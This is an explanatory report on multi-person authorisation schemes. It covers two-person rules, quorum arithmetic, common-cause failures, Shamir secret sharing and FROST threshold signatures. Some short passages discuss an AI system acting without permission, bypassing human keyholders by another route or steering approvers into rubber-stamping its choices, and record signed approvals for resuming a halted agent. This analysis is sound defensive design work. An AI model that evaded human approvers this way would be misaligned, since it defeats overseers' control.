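# Multi-person authorisation: requiring many independent people to act together to control a critical system

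## What multi-person authorisation is and what it guards against

Multi-person authorisation means arranging a system so that nobody can operate it alone. In an American missile silo, for example, two officers each have a launch key and must turn their keys at the same time to launch the missile. The switches are too far apart for one person to work both (Wellerstein, *Two-man rule*, 2018). The US Air Force regulation that Wellerstein quotes says the rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing either an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, which covers accidents as well as malice. The idea is also common outside the armed forces. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for Sandia National Laboratories, follows it through banking, computing, civil aviation, gambling, pharmaceuticals and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

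A far more demanding requirement is that at least thirteen separate people act at the same moment, with no automation and no single point of control. Searches have found no source that derives the number thirteen or explains where it came from, so this report treats the requirement as a specification, which can be tested like any other. Each of its five clauses excludes something different.

1. **At least thirteen.** This excludes action by any group of twelve or fewer, though it leaves open how many people in total have the right to consent.
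2. **Separate humans.** This excludes one person who has collected several keys, passwords or user accounts, and it excludes software posing as a person.
3. **Acting simultaneously.** This excludes someone who goes from lock to lock with borrowed keys, and it excludes stale consent, given last month and kept for later use.
4. **No single point of control.** This excludes the master key, the administrator who can rewrite the list of approvers, and any one machine or office whose capture hands over the whole system.
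5. **No automation.** This excludes software that supplies a missing consent, or that starts or continues the action with nobody present.

### The basic terms

An *approver* is a person whose consent counts towards the number required. A *keyholder* is an approver who consents by using a physical key, a device or a share of a secret.

*Dual control* is a rule that an action needs two people, neither of whom can perform it alone. A safe-deposit box, for example, has one lock for the customer's key and another for the bank's. The nearest equivalent in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is *dual authorization*, which requires at least two authorised people to be present and act, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. NIST's stricter *two-person control* comes from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems,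 which sets rules for classified American networks. It requires two people to keep the material under continuous surveillance, and both must know the security requirements. "Dual control" is a payment-card industry term. The PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* entry defines it as two or more separate parties working together, with equal responsibility for protecting the material.

NIST's requirement that each person be able to detect a wrong procedure is easy to overlook. A clerk who turns his key whenever his colleague nods does what the lock requires, but without that ability he does not meet the definition.

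*Split knowledge* means dividing a secret so that no one person knows enough to use it. The usual example, two bank employees who each know half of a vault combination, is slightly misleading because knowing half makes the whole easier to guess. An employee who knows three digits of a six-digit combination has only a thousand possibilities to try, compared with a million for a stranger. The cryptographic definition in NIST's *split knowledge* entry rules out this advantage. A key is divided into *n* shares, of which *k* are needed to rebuild it, and anyone with *k* − 1 shares learns nothing about the key except possibly its length.

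*Separation of duties* gives different steps of one task to different people. In the example from NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)* entry, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Under dual control, by contrast, two people carry out the same act together. The terms overlap in practice. NIST counts the two-person rule as one form of separation of duty, and Pedersen found that banks and computer departments call two-person control "segregation" or "separation" of duties. NIST also warns readers not to treat the definitions in its *Glossary* as "official" or "preferred".

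A *quorum* is a rule under which any *k* of *n* named approvers can authorise an action, and the number *k* is its *threshold*. A club that lets any two of its five officers sign a cheque has a two-of-five quorum. Makers of security equipment often write this as "M of N", as in Thales' product manual page *Quorum Policies*. A *unanimity rule* is the limiting case in which every named approver must consent, as when a house with three owners cannot be sold without all three signatures. The thirteen-person requirement could be a unanimity rule, with thirteen of thirteen, or a quorum, such as thirteen of twenty. One person's illness would block action under the unanimity rule, whereas the thirteen-of-twenty quorum could still act with up to seven people absent.

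### Chests, vaults and safe-deposit boxes

Locks that need several people to open them are much older than the Cold War, when some writers say two-person control began. According to Sycamore's *Church Chests*, Henry II of England ordered churches in 1166 to install money chests with three locks. A bishop, a priest and a religious layman each had a key, and all three had to be present to open the chest. Pickvance, who has studied surviving English chests, also dates an edict by Henry on chests for crusade money to 1166.

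*Inhabited Sacristies in Medieval England* (Willoughby, 2012) describes a similar instruction given to the collegiate church of St Mary at Warwick in 1441. New statutes from the bishop required a chest with three locks for the college's seal, its spare cash and the keys to its document chests. The dean, the treasurer and a resident canon were each to have one key. This was a unanimity rule, and under any such rule one absent person can block everyone else. When the dean drew up an inventory of the church's goods in February 1465, every other canon was away. If the other two keyholders had taken their keys with them, nobody could have opened the chest that day.

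American banks adopted dual control largely because they worried about lawsuits. Pedersen cites a committee of the American Bankers' Association which complained in 1904 that attendants were taking out and replacing customers' boxes, "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight." The boxes had two locks, but one person was opening both as a courtesy. By 1914 a safe-deposit company in Illinois could tell a court, as a matter of routine, that its boxes opened only when the customer and the company acted together.

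### What a second person stops

Requiring more than one person to approve an action is meant to guard against six threats: an honest mistake, a rogue insider, a thief with stolen credentials, coercion, a leader seizing power, and an AI system acting without permission. A second approver works well against only some of them.

Honest mistakes are the easiest to guard against, provided that the second person does some checking of his own. Pedersen describes "I See Everything Twice", a system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators each carry out the same change separately. The system accepts the change only if their results match, and otherwise discards the work. The two are unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas an administrator who merely approves a colleague's finished work may miss an error. The researchers also asked users to plant a back door,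 a hidden way into the system, by any method they chose. No two users chose the same method, so the system caught every attempt. But these users worked independently. Two administrators who agreed beforehand on the same back door would produce matching changes, and Pedersen accepts that the system alone does not protect against them.

Collusion also limits how well a second person can guard against a rogue insider. Under dual control, an insider cannot complete the action alone and must recruit or deceive his partner. In guidance that myctrl.tools reproduces as *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating the people who share the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. In the same guidance, NIST asks them to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response. NIST claims only that dividing tasks between people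 helps reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", according to the copy of its advice in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*.

An insider can also do harm by refusing to act. By Pedersen's account, Terry Childs, the only administrator with the keys to San Francisco's computer network, locked the city out of it for weeks in 2008 and at first withheld the keys even after his arrest. The city needed a rule that let others act without him, such as one allowing any two of three administrators to act. If there had been only two administrators and both had to consent, Childs could still have locked the city out by refusing. Adding people to a unanimity rule makes wrongful action harder but wrongful refusal easier, and a thirteen-of-thirteen rule would give each of thirteen people the power that Childs had.

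A quorum makes an attacker's job harder because, as Thales describes it, he must find others to collude with him or compromise several credentials. How much harder depends on how well the keyholders look after their keys. In the Great Gold Robbery of 1855, which Pedersen reconstructs, bullion travelled from London towards Paris in safes with two locks and two different keys. The thief, Edward Ager, got a wax impression of one key from an accomplice inside the railway company. He took his own impression of the other, which an employee at Folkestone kept in an unlocked cupboard. He could then open both locks himself, because a lock opens for anyone with the right key. The "separate humans" clause exists for this reason.

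Requiring a second person has a poor record against coercion. In November 1983 six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee had told the gang which guards these were. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both of them, obtained the keys and combinations, and left with three tons of gold. In December 2004 criminals in Northern Ireland took control of the homes of two Northern Bank officials who had vault keys. With their families under threat, the two men went to work as usual the next day and let the robbers in after closing time, which cost the bank £26.5 million. Pedersen, who opens his history with both robberies, found no early document that proposed a specific safeguard against this kind of coercion. The old rules called for honest employees, but honest employees can still be coerced.

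Keeping the two people apart helps somewhat. One security consultant advises credit unions to have one employee enter a branch alone at opening time while a colleague watches from outside. A robber waiting inside can threaten the first employee but cannot make her open a vault that needs both of them, and if she does not come out on time, the colleague calls the police. The protection lasts only while the two stay apart. Thirteen keyholders who lived and worked in different places would be far harder to capture than two, but a scheme that brought them all into one room to act simultaneously would lose much of that advantage.

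A leader seizing power is a different problem, because a leader can often choose, dismiss or give orders to the second person. Dividing authority is an old remedy. The early Roman Republic elected two chief magistrates so that each would restrain the other, and Pedersen treats this as a precursor of two-person control. He also quotes James Madison, who argued in 1788 that the holders of divided power need "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist one another, both of which a subordinate who owes his job to the leader lacks. Sharing power among several people was not enough to preserve the Republic. The triumvirates, in which three men shared control of Roman affairs, each ended with one man ruling. The missile officers' two keys do not guard against a leader either, because the rule binds the crew, while the president who gives the order needs nobody's consent.

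Like a rogue insider, an AI system acting without permission cannot perform an action alone if the only way to perform it is through a lock that needs two human keyholders. If the system has another route to the machinery, the keyholders are irrelevant, so the ban on a single point of control matters as much here as the number of people. The system may also get the approvers to authorise what it wants. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a review of how people supervise automated systems, describes arrangements in which a human approves a decision that a computer has already made, with no real room for judgement. Adding more approvers to such an arrangement would satisfy the clause on numbers but add very little safety.

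This is the best reason for the clause against automation, though Manheim and Homewood also make clear the clause's drawback. Some machinery, such as an engine's fuel-injection pump, works too fast for any human to supervise each action, so engineers set its limits in advance and let the controls enforce them. Thirteen people can therefore decide whether to switch on such a machine but cannot run it by hand.

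## How many people to require: the arithmetic of thresholds

A threshold can fail in two ways. Too few approvers may be available when needed, or an attacker may control enough approvers to act without the rest. Raising the threshold makes an attack harder but a shortage of approvers more likely. The same formula gives the probability of each failure.

The formula comes from reliability engineering. Bien (1969) applied it to spacecraft radiators in *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications*, a technical note for NASA. Such a radiator has several hundred sealed chambers that meteoroids may puncture, and it works as long as a minimum number survive. Bien calls this an *r-out-of-n* system. A quorum has the same structure, with people in place of chambers.

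### The formula

If any two of three approvers can authorise an action, and each is available 90% of the time independently of the others, the group can act about 97% of the time. The chance that all three are available is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The chance that one particular pair is available while the third person is away is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two people are available is 3 × 0.081 = 0.243. Adding 0.729 and 0.243 gives 0.972.

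The general case works in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that any one approver is available. The chance that *i* particular people are available and the other *n* − *i* are not is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(*n*, *i*) ways of choosing *i* people from *n*, so the chance that exactly *i* people are available is C(*n*, *i*) times that figure. The group can act if *i* is *k* or more, so the last step is to add up the results for every *i* from *k* to *n*:

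P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ from *i* = *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *i*) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

An attacker who controls *k* approvers' consent can authorise the action. The chance of such a compromise comes from the same formula, with *p* replaced by *q*, the chance that an attacker controls any one approver's consent through theft, bribery, threats or deception.

An attacker who only wants to prevent an action needs a *blocking group*, the smallest number of approvers who can stop it by withholding consent. Its size is *n* − *k* + 1. In a three-of-seven quorum, if four people refuse, the other three can still act, but a fifth refusal stops them. The same formula appears in reliability engineering, where NIST's handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* notes that an *r*-out-of-*n* system fails when the (*n* − *r* + 1)th component fails.

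The table shows the formula's results for four designs, assuming that each approver is available 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) and that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any given approver (*q* = 0.05).

| Design | Chance that enough approvers are available | Chance that an attacker controls enough approvers | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 3-of-7 | 0.9998 | 0.0038 | 5 |
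| 13-of-13 | 0.25 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |
| 13-of-20 | 0.9996 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 |

These values of *p* and *q* are illustrations, not measurements. At these values, three-of-seven is slightly easier to compromise than two-of-two, even though it requires an extra person, because an attacker can target any of 35 different groups of three. But three-of-seven is almost always able to act, whereas two-of-two is unable to act nearly a fifth of the time.

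Thirteen-of-thirteen is by far the hardest to compromise and the least available. On a random day, there is a one in four chance that all thirteen people are available. Raising that to 99% would require each person to be available 99.92% of the time, which leaves less than seven hours a year for sleep, illness and travel combined. Thirteen-of-twenty reaches 99% if each person is available about 84% of the time.

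### Thirteen out of how many?

"At least thirteen" sets *k* but not *n*, the total number of approvers, and most of a scheme's behaviour depends on *n*. If there are exactly thirteen approvers, any one of them can block the action, as Childs could in San Francisco. With *q* at 0.05, an attacker has a 49% chance of controlling at least one approver and so being able to block the action, though he has almost no chance of controlling all thirteen, which he would need to start it.

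A few spare approvers greatly increase availability. Having fourteen approvers instead of thirteen raises it from 25% to 58%, and having sixteen raises it to 93%. With twenty, availability is so close to 100% that more spares add almost nothing.

Having too many spare approvers is also dangerous. With a hundred approvers, an attacker still needs only thirteen, and the chance that he has compromised that many is about 0.0015, not much better than the 0.0025 for two-of-two. With a thousand approvers, about fifty would be compromised on average, so he would almost certainly have his thirteen. A large pool also allows contradictory orders. With 26 or more approvers, two separate groups of thirteen can authorise opposite actions at the same time. In a pool of twenty, any two groups of thirteen share at least six people, who would have to consent to both actions.

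A contributor to *Threshold ECDSA Signatures*, a forum discussion about ways for computers to sign jointly, made a similar comparison. He worried that five organisations might lose their keys in Liquid, a blockchain in which eleven of fifteen must sign. He argued that an eleven-of-31 scheme would be equally safe, because eleven would still have to collude, and that it could survive twenty lost keys. It could survive those losses, but it would be less safe than the original scheme. An attacker facing 31 organisations has about 85 million groups of eleven to choose from, compared with 1,365 when there are fifteen. At *q* = 0.05, the attacker is roughly 30,000 times as likely to succeed, although the chance is still about one in six million.

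As a rule of thumb, the fraction *k*/*n* for a large group should lie well above *q* and well below *p*. Bien's tables show why. They give the reliability each component must have for a system to work 99% of the time if it needs 80% of its components. The required reliability is 95% with ten components, 88% with a hundred and 83% with a thousand. The proportion of working components strays less from its average in a larger group, so each component needs to be only a little more reliable than the 80% the system requires.

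A thirteen-of-twenty rule requires 65% of the members to act. This is easy to meet if each person is available 90% of the time, but 90% is optimistic when everyone must act simultaneously, because *p* is then the chance that a person can act at one particular moment. Suppose that nights, meetings and flights reduce it to 60%. A thirteen-of-twenty group can then act only 42% of the time, while a three-of-seven group can still act 90% of the time. Enlarging the group while still requiring 65% would make it even less likely to reach the threshold, because average availability is below 65%. The designer would have to lower the number of people required, add approvers without raising that number, or arrange a time in advance.

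### Thirteens in distributed computing

Thirteen is used as a threshold in computing, but for machines or organisations rather than people. Wormhole, a service that carries messages between blockchains, requires signatures from thirteen of its nineteen "Guardians", which are computers run by established companies. Wormhole explains the choice of nineteen as a trade-off between spreading control more widely and limiting the cost of checking signatures, which rises in proportion to the number of signers. Thirteen is the smallest whole number above two-thirds of nineteen.

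The Internet Computer, a blockchain network, divides its machines into groups called subnets. Most subnets have thirteen machines and can tolerate four malicious ones, according to the opening post of the forum thread *Security of Subnet with 13 Nodes*. Internet Computer's *Fault tolerance* explains that at least two-thirds of a subnet's machines must sign each result, so a subnet of thirteen needs nine signatures.

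A system needs 3*f* + 1 machines to withstand *f* faulty ones, including machines that send false messages, so it needs thirteen to withstand four. Four machines may never reply, so the system cannot wait for more than nine replies. Any two groups of nine out of thirteen share at least five members, and since no more than four are faulty, at least one of those five is working correctly. That machine will not sign two conflicting results, so the system cannot approve both. Twelve machines would be too few, because the system could wait for only eight replies, and two groups of eight might share just four members, all of them faulty.

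This reasoning explains why a computer network might choose thirteen, but it does not apply to the thirteen-person requirement. That requirement means thirteen people must consent, whereas the subnet requires nine. Thirteen signatures also do not show that thirteen people took part, because a company that runs a Guardian may have one employee in charge of it or fifty.

The user who started the thread thought four was a low number to tolerate. Someone replied that different parties control the machines, which are spread around the world, so the defence of thirteen relied on the machines being independent.

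Wormhole's documentation shows that a message can have more signatures than independent checks. On some blockchains, only a subset of Guardians observes events directly. If that subset has nine members and seven of them must agree, the other Guardians wait for those seven before signing. The message ends up with thirteen signatures, but several of the signers may not have observed the event themselves. The relevant threshold for a false report is therefore seven mistaken or dishonest observers. Wormhole presents the seven-of-nine rule as a safeguard because it stops an even smaller number from getting the other Guardians to sign.

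### When approvers fail together

The figures in the table depend on approvers failing independently, which people in the same scheme rarely do. The Northern Bank robbers captured both officials in one operation, and a forged order that deceives one officer may well deceive his colleagues.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such events can undo the benefit of spare components. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem, starting with an American reactor safety study in 1975.

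The usual way to account for it is the *beta-factor model*, devised by the engineer Fleming. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group, and beta is the proportion in the second category.

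The lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give an example with ten components, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. If beta is just 1%, the chance is about 10⁻⁴, ten thousand trillion times as high. Making the components ten times as reliable does not restore the lost safety, because it reduces the independent figure by a factor of ten billion but the common-cause figure only tenfold.

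For a quorum, let *c* be the chance that a single event compromises every approver. If the event happens, the attacker has everyone. If it does not, which has probability 1 − *c*, he must still collect *k* approvers separately. The total risk is therefore:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × (the independent figure)

No choice of *k* or *n* can bring this below *c*. The next table shows the total for three designs, again with *q* at 0.05. One is four-of-seven, which can act 99.7% of the time when *p* is 0.9.

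| Chance that one event compromises everyone (*c*) | 3-of-7 | 4-of-7 | 13-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | 0.019% | 0.00000000007% |
| 0.01% | 0.39% | 0.029% | 0.010% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Moving from three-of-seven to thirteen-of-twenty would cut the risk by a factor of more than five billion if approvers were fully independent, but it cuts the risk only about fivefold when *c* is 0.1%. Nearly all of that fivefold improvement comes from raising the threshold from three to four among the same seven people, which reduces the risk from 0.48% to 0.12%. Going on to thirteen-of-twenty removes only another 0.02 percentage points.

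Setting *c* to 0.1% and *q* to 0.05 assumes that about 2% of the compromises each approver faces would strike everyone, which is a beta of about 0.02. One method of estimating beta for equipment, due to Humphreys, grades a system on eight factors and adds up the scores. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a version for nuclear control systems in which beta ranges from 0.001, with the best grades throughout, to 0.3, with the worst. The assumed 0.02 falls within that range. With a beta of 0.001, thirteen-of-twenty would be about 76 times as safe as three-of-seven, but with a beta of 0.3 it would be only about 1.2 times as safe.

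So 0.02 is a moderate assumption for machinery, but it could easily be too low for people. The lecture notes list human common causes that include following a mistaken leader, incorrect training, poor management, a new disease and concern for families. The notes describe faults of training and management as especially hard to anticipate or correct, because the conditions that make them likely also discourage anyone from preparing for them. This arithmetic cannot show how far real colleagues depend on one another, which has to be tested by experiment.

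Common causes also reduce availability. If there is a 1% chance that a storm or a telephone failure keeps everyone away, a quorum can be available at most 99% of the time, however many spare members the group has.

### Where thirteen makes a difference

Once a modest threshold is in place, a designer who believes the figures above should put more effort into reducing *c* than into recruiting approvers. Halving *c* halves the risk of a thirteen-of-twenty scheme, while recruiting more approvers has no noticeable effect. Several of the requirement's other clauses help reduce *c*. For example, the ban on a single point of control rules out a master key, which is the clearest example of a common cause.

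A high threshold is worthwhile when individual approvers are easy to compromise. Suppose a determined state has a 30% chance of bribing, threatening or deceiving any given approver. Four-of-seven would then fail 13% of the time. Thirteen-of-twenty would fail about 0.2% of the time, even with *c* at 0.1%, because the attacker would seldom manage to compromise thirteen people.

The beta-factor model is too pessimistic about some real events, because it assumes that a common cause strikes everyone. According to the lecture notes, it may strike only part of the group. The related *binomial failure rate* model allows for this by giving each member a separate chance of escaping. For example, if a convincing false message deceives each approver independently with a probability of one half, it will deceive enough of them to meet a three-of-seven threshold 77% of the time, but a thirteen-of-twenty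 threshold only 13% of the time, so requiring more people still helps against this sort of attack.

The protection a threshold gives depends on where the approvers come from. Suppose that thirteen of twenty approvers must consent, that five work for each of four organisations, and that whoever controls an organisation controls its staff. An attacker who controls two organisations has ten approvers, which is too few, but one who controls three has fifteen, so the scheme is effectively three-of-four. If each organisation independently has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the chance of compromise is about 0.0005, compared with 6.8 × 10⁻¹³ for twenty unconnected people who each carry the same risk. If the twenty came from just two organisations, ten from each, an attacker would need both, and the chance would be 0.0025, the same as for a two-of-two scheme.

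## How a lock counts people: physical keys, shared secrets and joint signatures

A lock cannot directly detect whether thirteen people have acted or one person has acted thirteen times, although the arithmetic of thresholds assumes that it can. It responds to something people do or hold, such as a turned switch, a secret number or a signed message, and an attacker may be able to supply this without the required people.

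### Switches and padlocks

A designer can require two people to act together by wiring two spring-loaded key switches in series, so that current flows only while both are held closed. The switches are mounted too far apart for one person to reach both, as in a missile silo, so a thief who has stolen both keys still cannot complete the circuit alone. The distance provides a crude physical test for two separate people, which no cryptographic method provides. One person might still extend their reach with a string or a lever, and the circuit does not identify who is holding the switches.

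Thirteen key switches wired in series would require all thirteen keyholders to act. A system that accepts any thirteen of twenty keys needs a circuit that counts closed switches. In either case, a technician who can reach the cable behind the switches can join the wires without using any keys.

Padlocks also suit a unanimity rule, with one lock and one key per person, as on the medieval church chests, but they suit quorums very badly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) repeats a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock that any sixth scientist can open. There are 462 groups of five, and each scientist is outside 252 of them. By the same reasoning, a thirteen-of-twenty cabinet would need 125,970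 locks, and each keyholder would carry 50,388 keys.

### Dividing a secret into shares

Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of locks. It is a form of *secret sharing* and meets the strict cryptographic definition of split knowledge, under which too few shares reveal nothing about the secret.

Suppose that the secret is 5 and that any three people should be able to rebuild it. The *dealer*, the person or program that divides the secret, picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial

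q(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each person receives the value of q at a different x:

- q(1) = 5 + 3 + 2 = 10
- q(2) = 5 + 6 + 8 = 19, which leaves 2
- q(3) = 5 + 9 + 18 = 32, which leaves 15

The secret is q(0), which nobody receives. Just as two points fix a straight line, three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three shares determine the whole polynomial. For the shares at 1, 2 and 3, the rule for finding q(0) is to take three times the first share, subtract three times the second and add the third. These multipliers work because they cancel the dealer's random numbers. The coefficient of x appears 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 times in the total and the coefficient of x² appears 3 − 12 + 9 = 0 times, while the secret appears 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 time. With the shares above:

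3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15 = 39, which leaves 5

Suppose the first two keyholders try to cheat the third. They know 10 and 2, so by the rule the secret is 24 plus the missing share, which is the same as 7 plus the missing share modulo 17. If the missing share is 0, the secret is 7; if it is 1, the secret is 8, and so on, with each of the seventeen possible shares giving a different secret. Because the dealer picked his two numbers at random, every possibility is equally likely, and the two cheats know no more about the secret than a stranger does. The bank employee who knows half of a vault combination, by contrast, has fewer combinations left to try than a stranger.

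This depends on the remainders, because in ordinary arithmetic with no negative coefficients, a first share of 10 would show that the secret was no larger than 10.

A secret with only seventeen possible values is easy to guess, so real schemes use far larger numbers, often more than seventy digits long. For a threshold of thirteen, the polynomial's coefficients are the secret and twelve random numbers, and any twelve shares leave every possible secret equally likely. Each of twenty keyholders holds one number no longer than the secret, instead of 50,388 physical keys.

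### Collecting separate signatures

Secret sharing protects a secret until people combine their shares, but many actions need only proof of consent, which a *digital signature* provides. Each approver has a private key, which stays on his device, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. He uses the private key to sign a message such as "restart pump 4". Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The machine that controls the pump keeps a list of the approvers' public keys. It checks each signature against the list, counts the approvers whose signatures are valid, and restarts the pump once the count reaches the threshold.

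Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built software of this kind to record who allowed a halted AI agent to resume. He tested it with three keys and seven scenarios, running each scenario 1,000 times. The software accepted every approval with enough valid signatures and rejected every one with too few signatures, a forged signature or the same key counted twice. The repetitions add little, because checking a signature gives the same answer each time. The experiment tested only signatures, with no people taking part, and Fernandez places stolen keys outside the scope of his basic design.

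Someone has to trust the machine that counts the people. This machine is often a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that stores a cryptographic key and uses it only under set conditions. In a three-of-seven arrangement, seven keyholders each have a card, and the module uses its key only after three of them present their cards. The custodians of the internet's root key use such modules. However, the module may hold the complete key, and then the threshold is only a rule in its software.

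### Signing together without rebuilding the key

A *threshold signature* is a digital signature that *k* parties make jointly without any of them ever holding the whole key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how to divide the work of making a Schnorr signature, a common type that one person can also make alone.

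To make a Schnorr signature alone, the signer picks a random number *r*, which he will use only once. He then computes a *challenge*, *c*, from the message, his public key and a disguised version of *r*. The main part of the signature is

z = r + c × key

Publishing *z* does not reveal the key, because *r* masks it. The formula uses only multiplication and addition, so several people can each compute a part of it from their shares. The table continues the earlier example, where the key is 5, and uses a challenge of 4.

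| Keyholder | Share | Multiplier | One-time number | Contribution, modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 6 + 4 × 3 × 10 = 126, which leaves 7 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 − 4 × 3 × 2 = −23, which leaves 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 9 | 9 + 4 × 1 × 15 = 69, which leaves 1 |

The contributions add up to 19, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17. One person with the whole key, 5, and the one-time number 16 (the sum of 6, 1 and 9) would get 16 + 4 × 5 = 36, which also leaves a remainder of 2. The three keyholders have produced the same signature without the whole key appearing anywhere.

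FROST produces a joint signature in two rounds. In the first, each signer generates two one-time numbers and publishes a *commitment* to each, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. In the second, a coordinator sends every signer the message and the full set of commitments. Each signer multiplies one of their two numbers by a factor that depends on the message and on everyone's commitments, then uses the result and the other number to compute a contribution. The coordinator adds up the contributions to form the signature. The factor ties each contribution to one message and one set of signers, which blocks a forgery attack that worked against earlier methods.

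Signers must never reuse a one-time number. If the first keyholder used 6 again with a challenge of 5, his contribution would be 156, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17. An observer could subtract the keyholder's earlier contribution, 7, from 3. This cancels the 6 and shows that three times his share leaves a remainder of 13, so his share must be 10.

A finished threshold signature looks exactly like one person's, so existing equipment can check it without modification. But it does not show who signed, or whether the key was ever divided. A group that uses threshold signatures therefore has to find another way to record who signed, which separate signatures would show automatically.

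A refusal is also more disruptive than the threshold suggests, because every signer the coordinator selects must finish the procedure. If he selects thirteen out of twenty and one refuses, the attempt fails and he must start again with a different thirteen. Selecting sixteen as a precaution makes failure more likely, because all sixteen must then finish. It still takes eight refusals to block a thirteen-of-twenty scheme permanently, but one uncooperative member can waste many attempts until the coordinator leaves him out. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a protocol that wraps around FROST to deal with this.

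### Where one person can still take control

All these mechanisms can satisfy the clause on numbers while failing the ban on a single point of control.

In plain secret sharing, the dealer knows the secret before anyone else has a share. Connolly and colleagues write that the participants must trust him to generate good random numbers, keep the secret confidential, and delete it once he has sent out the shares. Even if the participants check that their shares are consistent with one another, they cannot tell whether he kept a copy.

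The machine that rebuilds the secret is just as exposed. Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry magnetic cards, each with one share of the key that signs the company's cheques. With any three cards, a device can rebuild the key, sign a cheque and destroy the key. Shamir argued that the device needs no protection from inspection because it contains no secret information, which is true while it is idle. But someone who altered it beforehand could make it save a copy of the key the first time three honest executives used it, then use that copy to sign cheques alone.

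*Distributed key generation* removes the dealer by having every member deal part of the key. Suppose that three people secretly choose 4, 9 and 9. Each splits his number using his own polynomial and gives everyone, including himself, one share. If the polynomials are 4 + x + 6x², 9 + 12x + 3x² and 9 + 7x + 10x², the first person gets 11, 7 and 9, which add up to 27 and leave 10 when divided by 17. The other two get 2 and 15 in the same way. These are the shares from the earlier example, and the joint key is 4 + 9 + 9 = 22, which leaves 5. This time nobody has chosen or seen the key. If the group then uses threshold signatures, no machine needs to rebuild it either.

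FROST still has a coordinator, which chooses the signers and sends them the message. The coordinator holds no secret and cannot forge a signature, even with the help of *k* − 1 corrupt signers, but it can stop the group from signing. A group can operate without a coordinator if every member communicates with all the others.

These methods are mature enough to specify but are not yet official standards. RFC 9591, the FROST specification, is not a standard, covers key generation only in an appendix on using a dealer, and does not protect against quantum computers. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit threshold methods for public analysis, to build up reference material that may lead to recommendations later. NIST counted 26 preliminary proposals in the first round and ten in the second, including FROST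 and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The third round has 24, with talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026. NIST will confirm the deadlines for full submissions only after those talks.

Distributed key generation and threshold signing still leave an administrator who decides which keys count. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design* (Smith, 2019) argues that when an administrator declares which key belongs to whom, every later signature depends on him and on the computers he runs. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers could replace thirteen public keys with thirteen of his own. With threshold signatures, the whole group has a single public key, but he could replace that too.

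Fernandez tested a corrupted list by registering the wrong public key for one approver. The software rejected all 1,000 of her genuine signatures, which shows that a wrong entry locks out the real approver. He did not test the most dangerous case, in which an attacker holds the private key that matches the false entry and whose signatures would therefore pass.

Fernandez's design requires signed authorisation for any change to the list, which is sensible if enough people must sign. The basic form requires only one signature, and requiring more is optional. If an action needs thirteen approvers but one person can change the list, the scheme's real threshold is one. The same is true if one person can change the threshold.

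The remaining weak point is the supplier of the *firmware*, the software built into a device. A supplier could issue an update that makes a security module accept one approval instead of requiring thirteen, or makes a signing device leak its share. FROST mixes each signer's secret share into the signer's one-time numbers to protect against poor random numbers, but this does not help if the firmware is malicious. If all the keyholders use the same model, one bad update could compromise all their devices at once, which is a common-cause failure.

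Buying the devices from several suppliers reduces the danger. In a thirteen-of-twenty scheme, three suppliers could provide seven, seven and six devices. A dishonest supplier would then control at most seven approvals, too few to act. If it disabled its devices instead, the remaining devices could still meet the threshold. With only two suppliers, one must provide at least ten devices, enough to block every action. Using several suppliers for the devices does not protect the machine that checks the approvals and carries out the action. If there is only one such machine, whoever writes its firmware can make it act without any approvals.

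### Keys are not people

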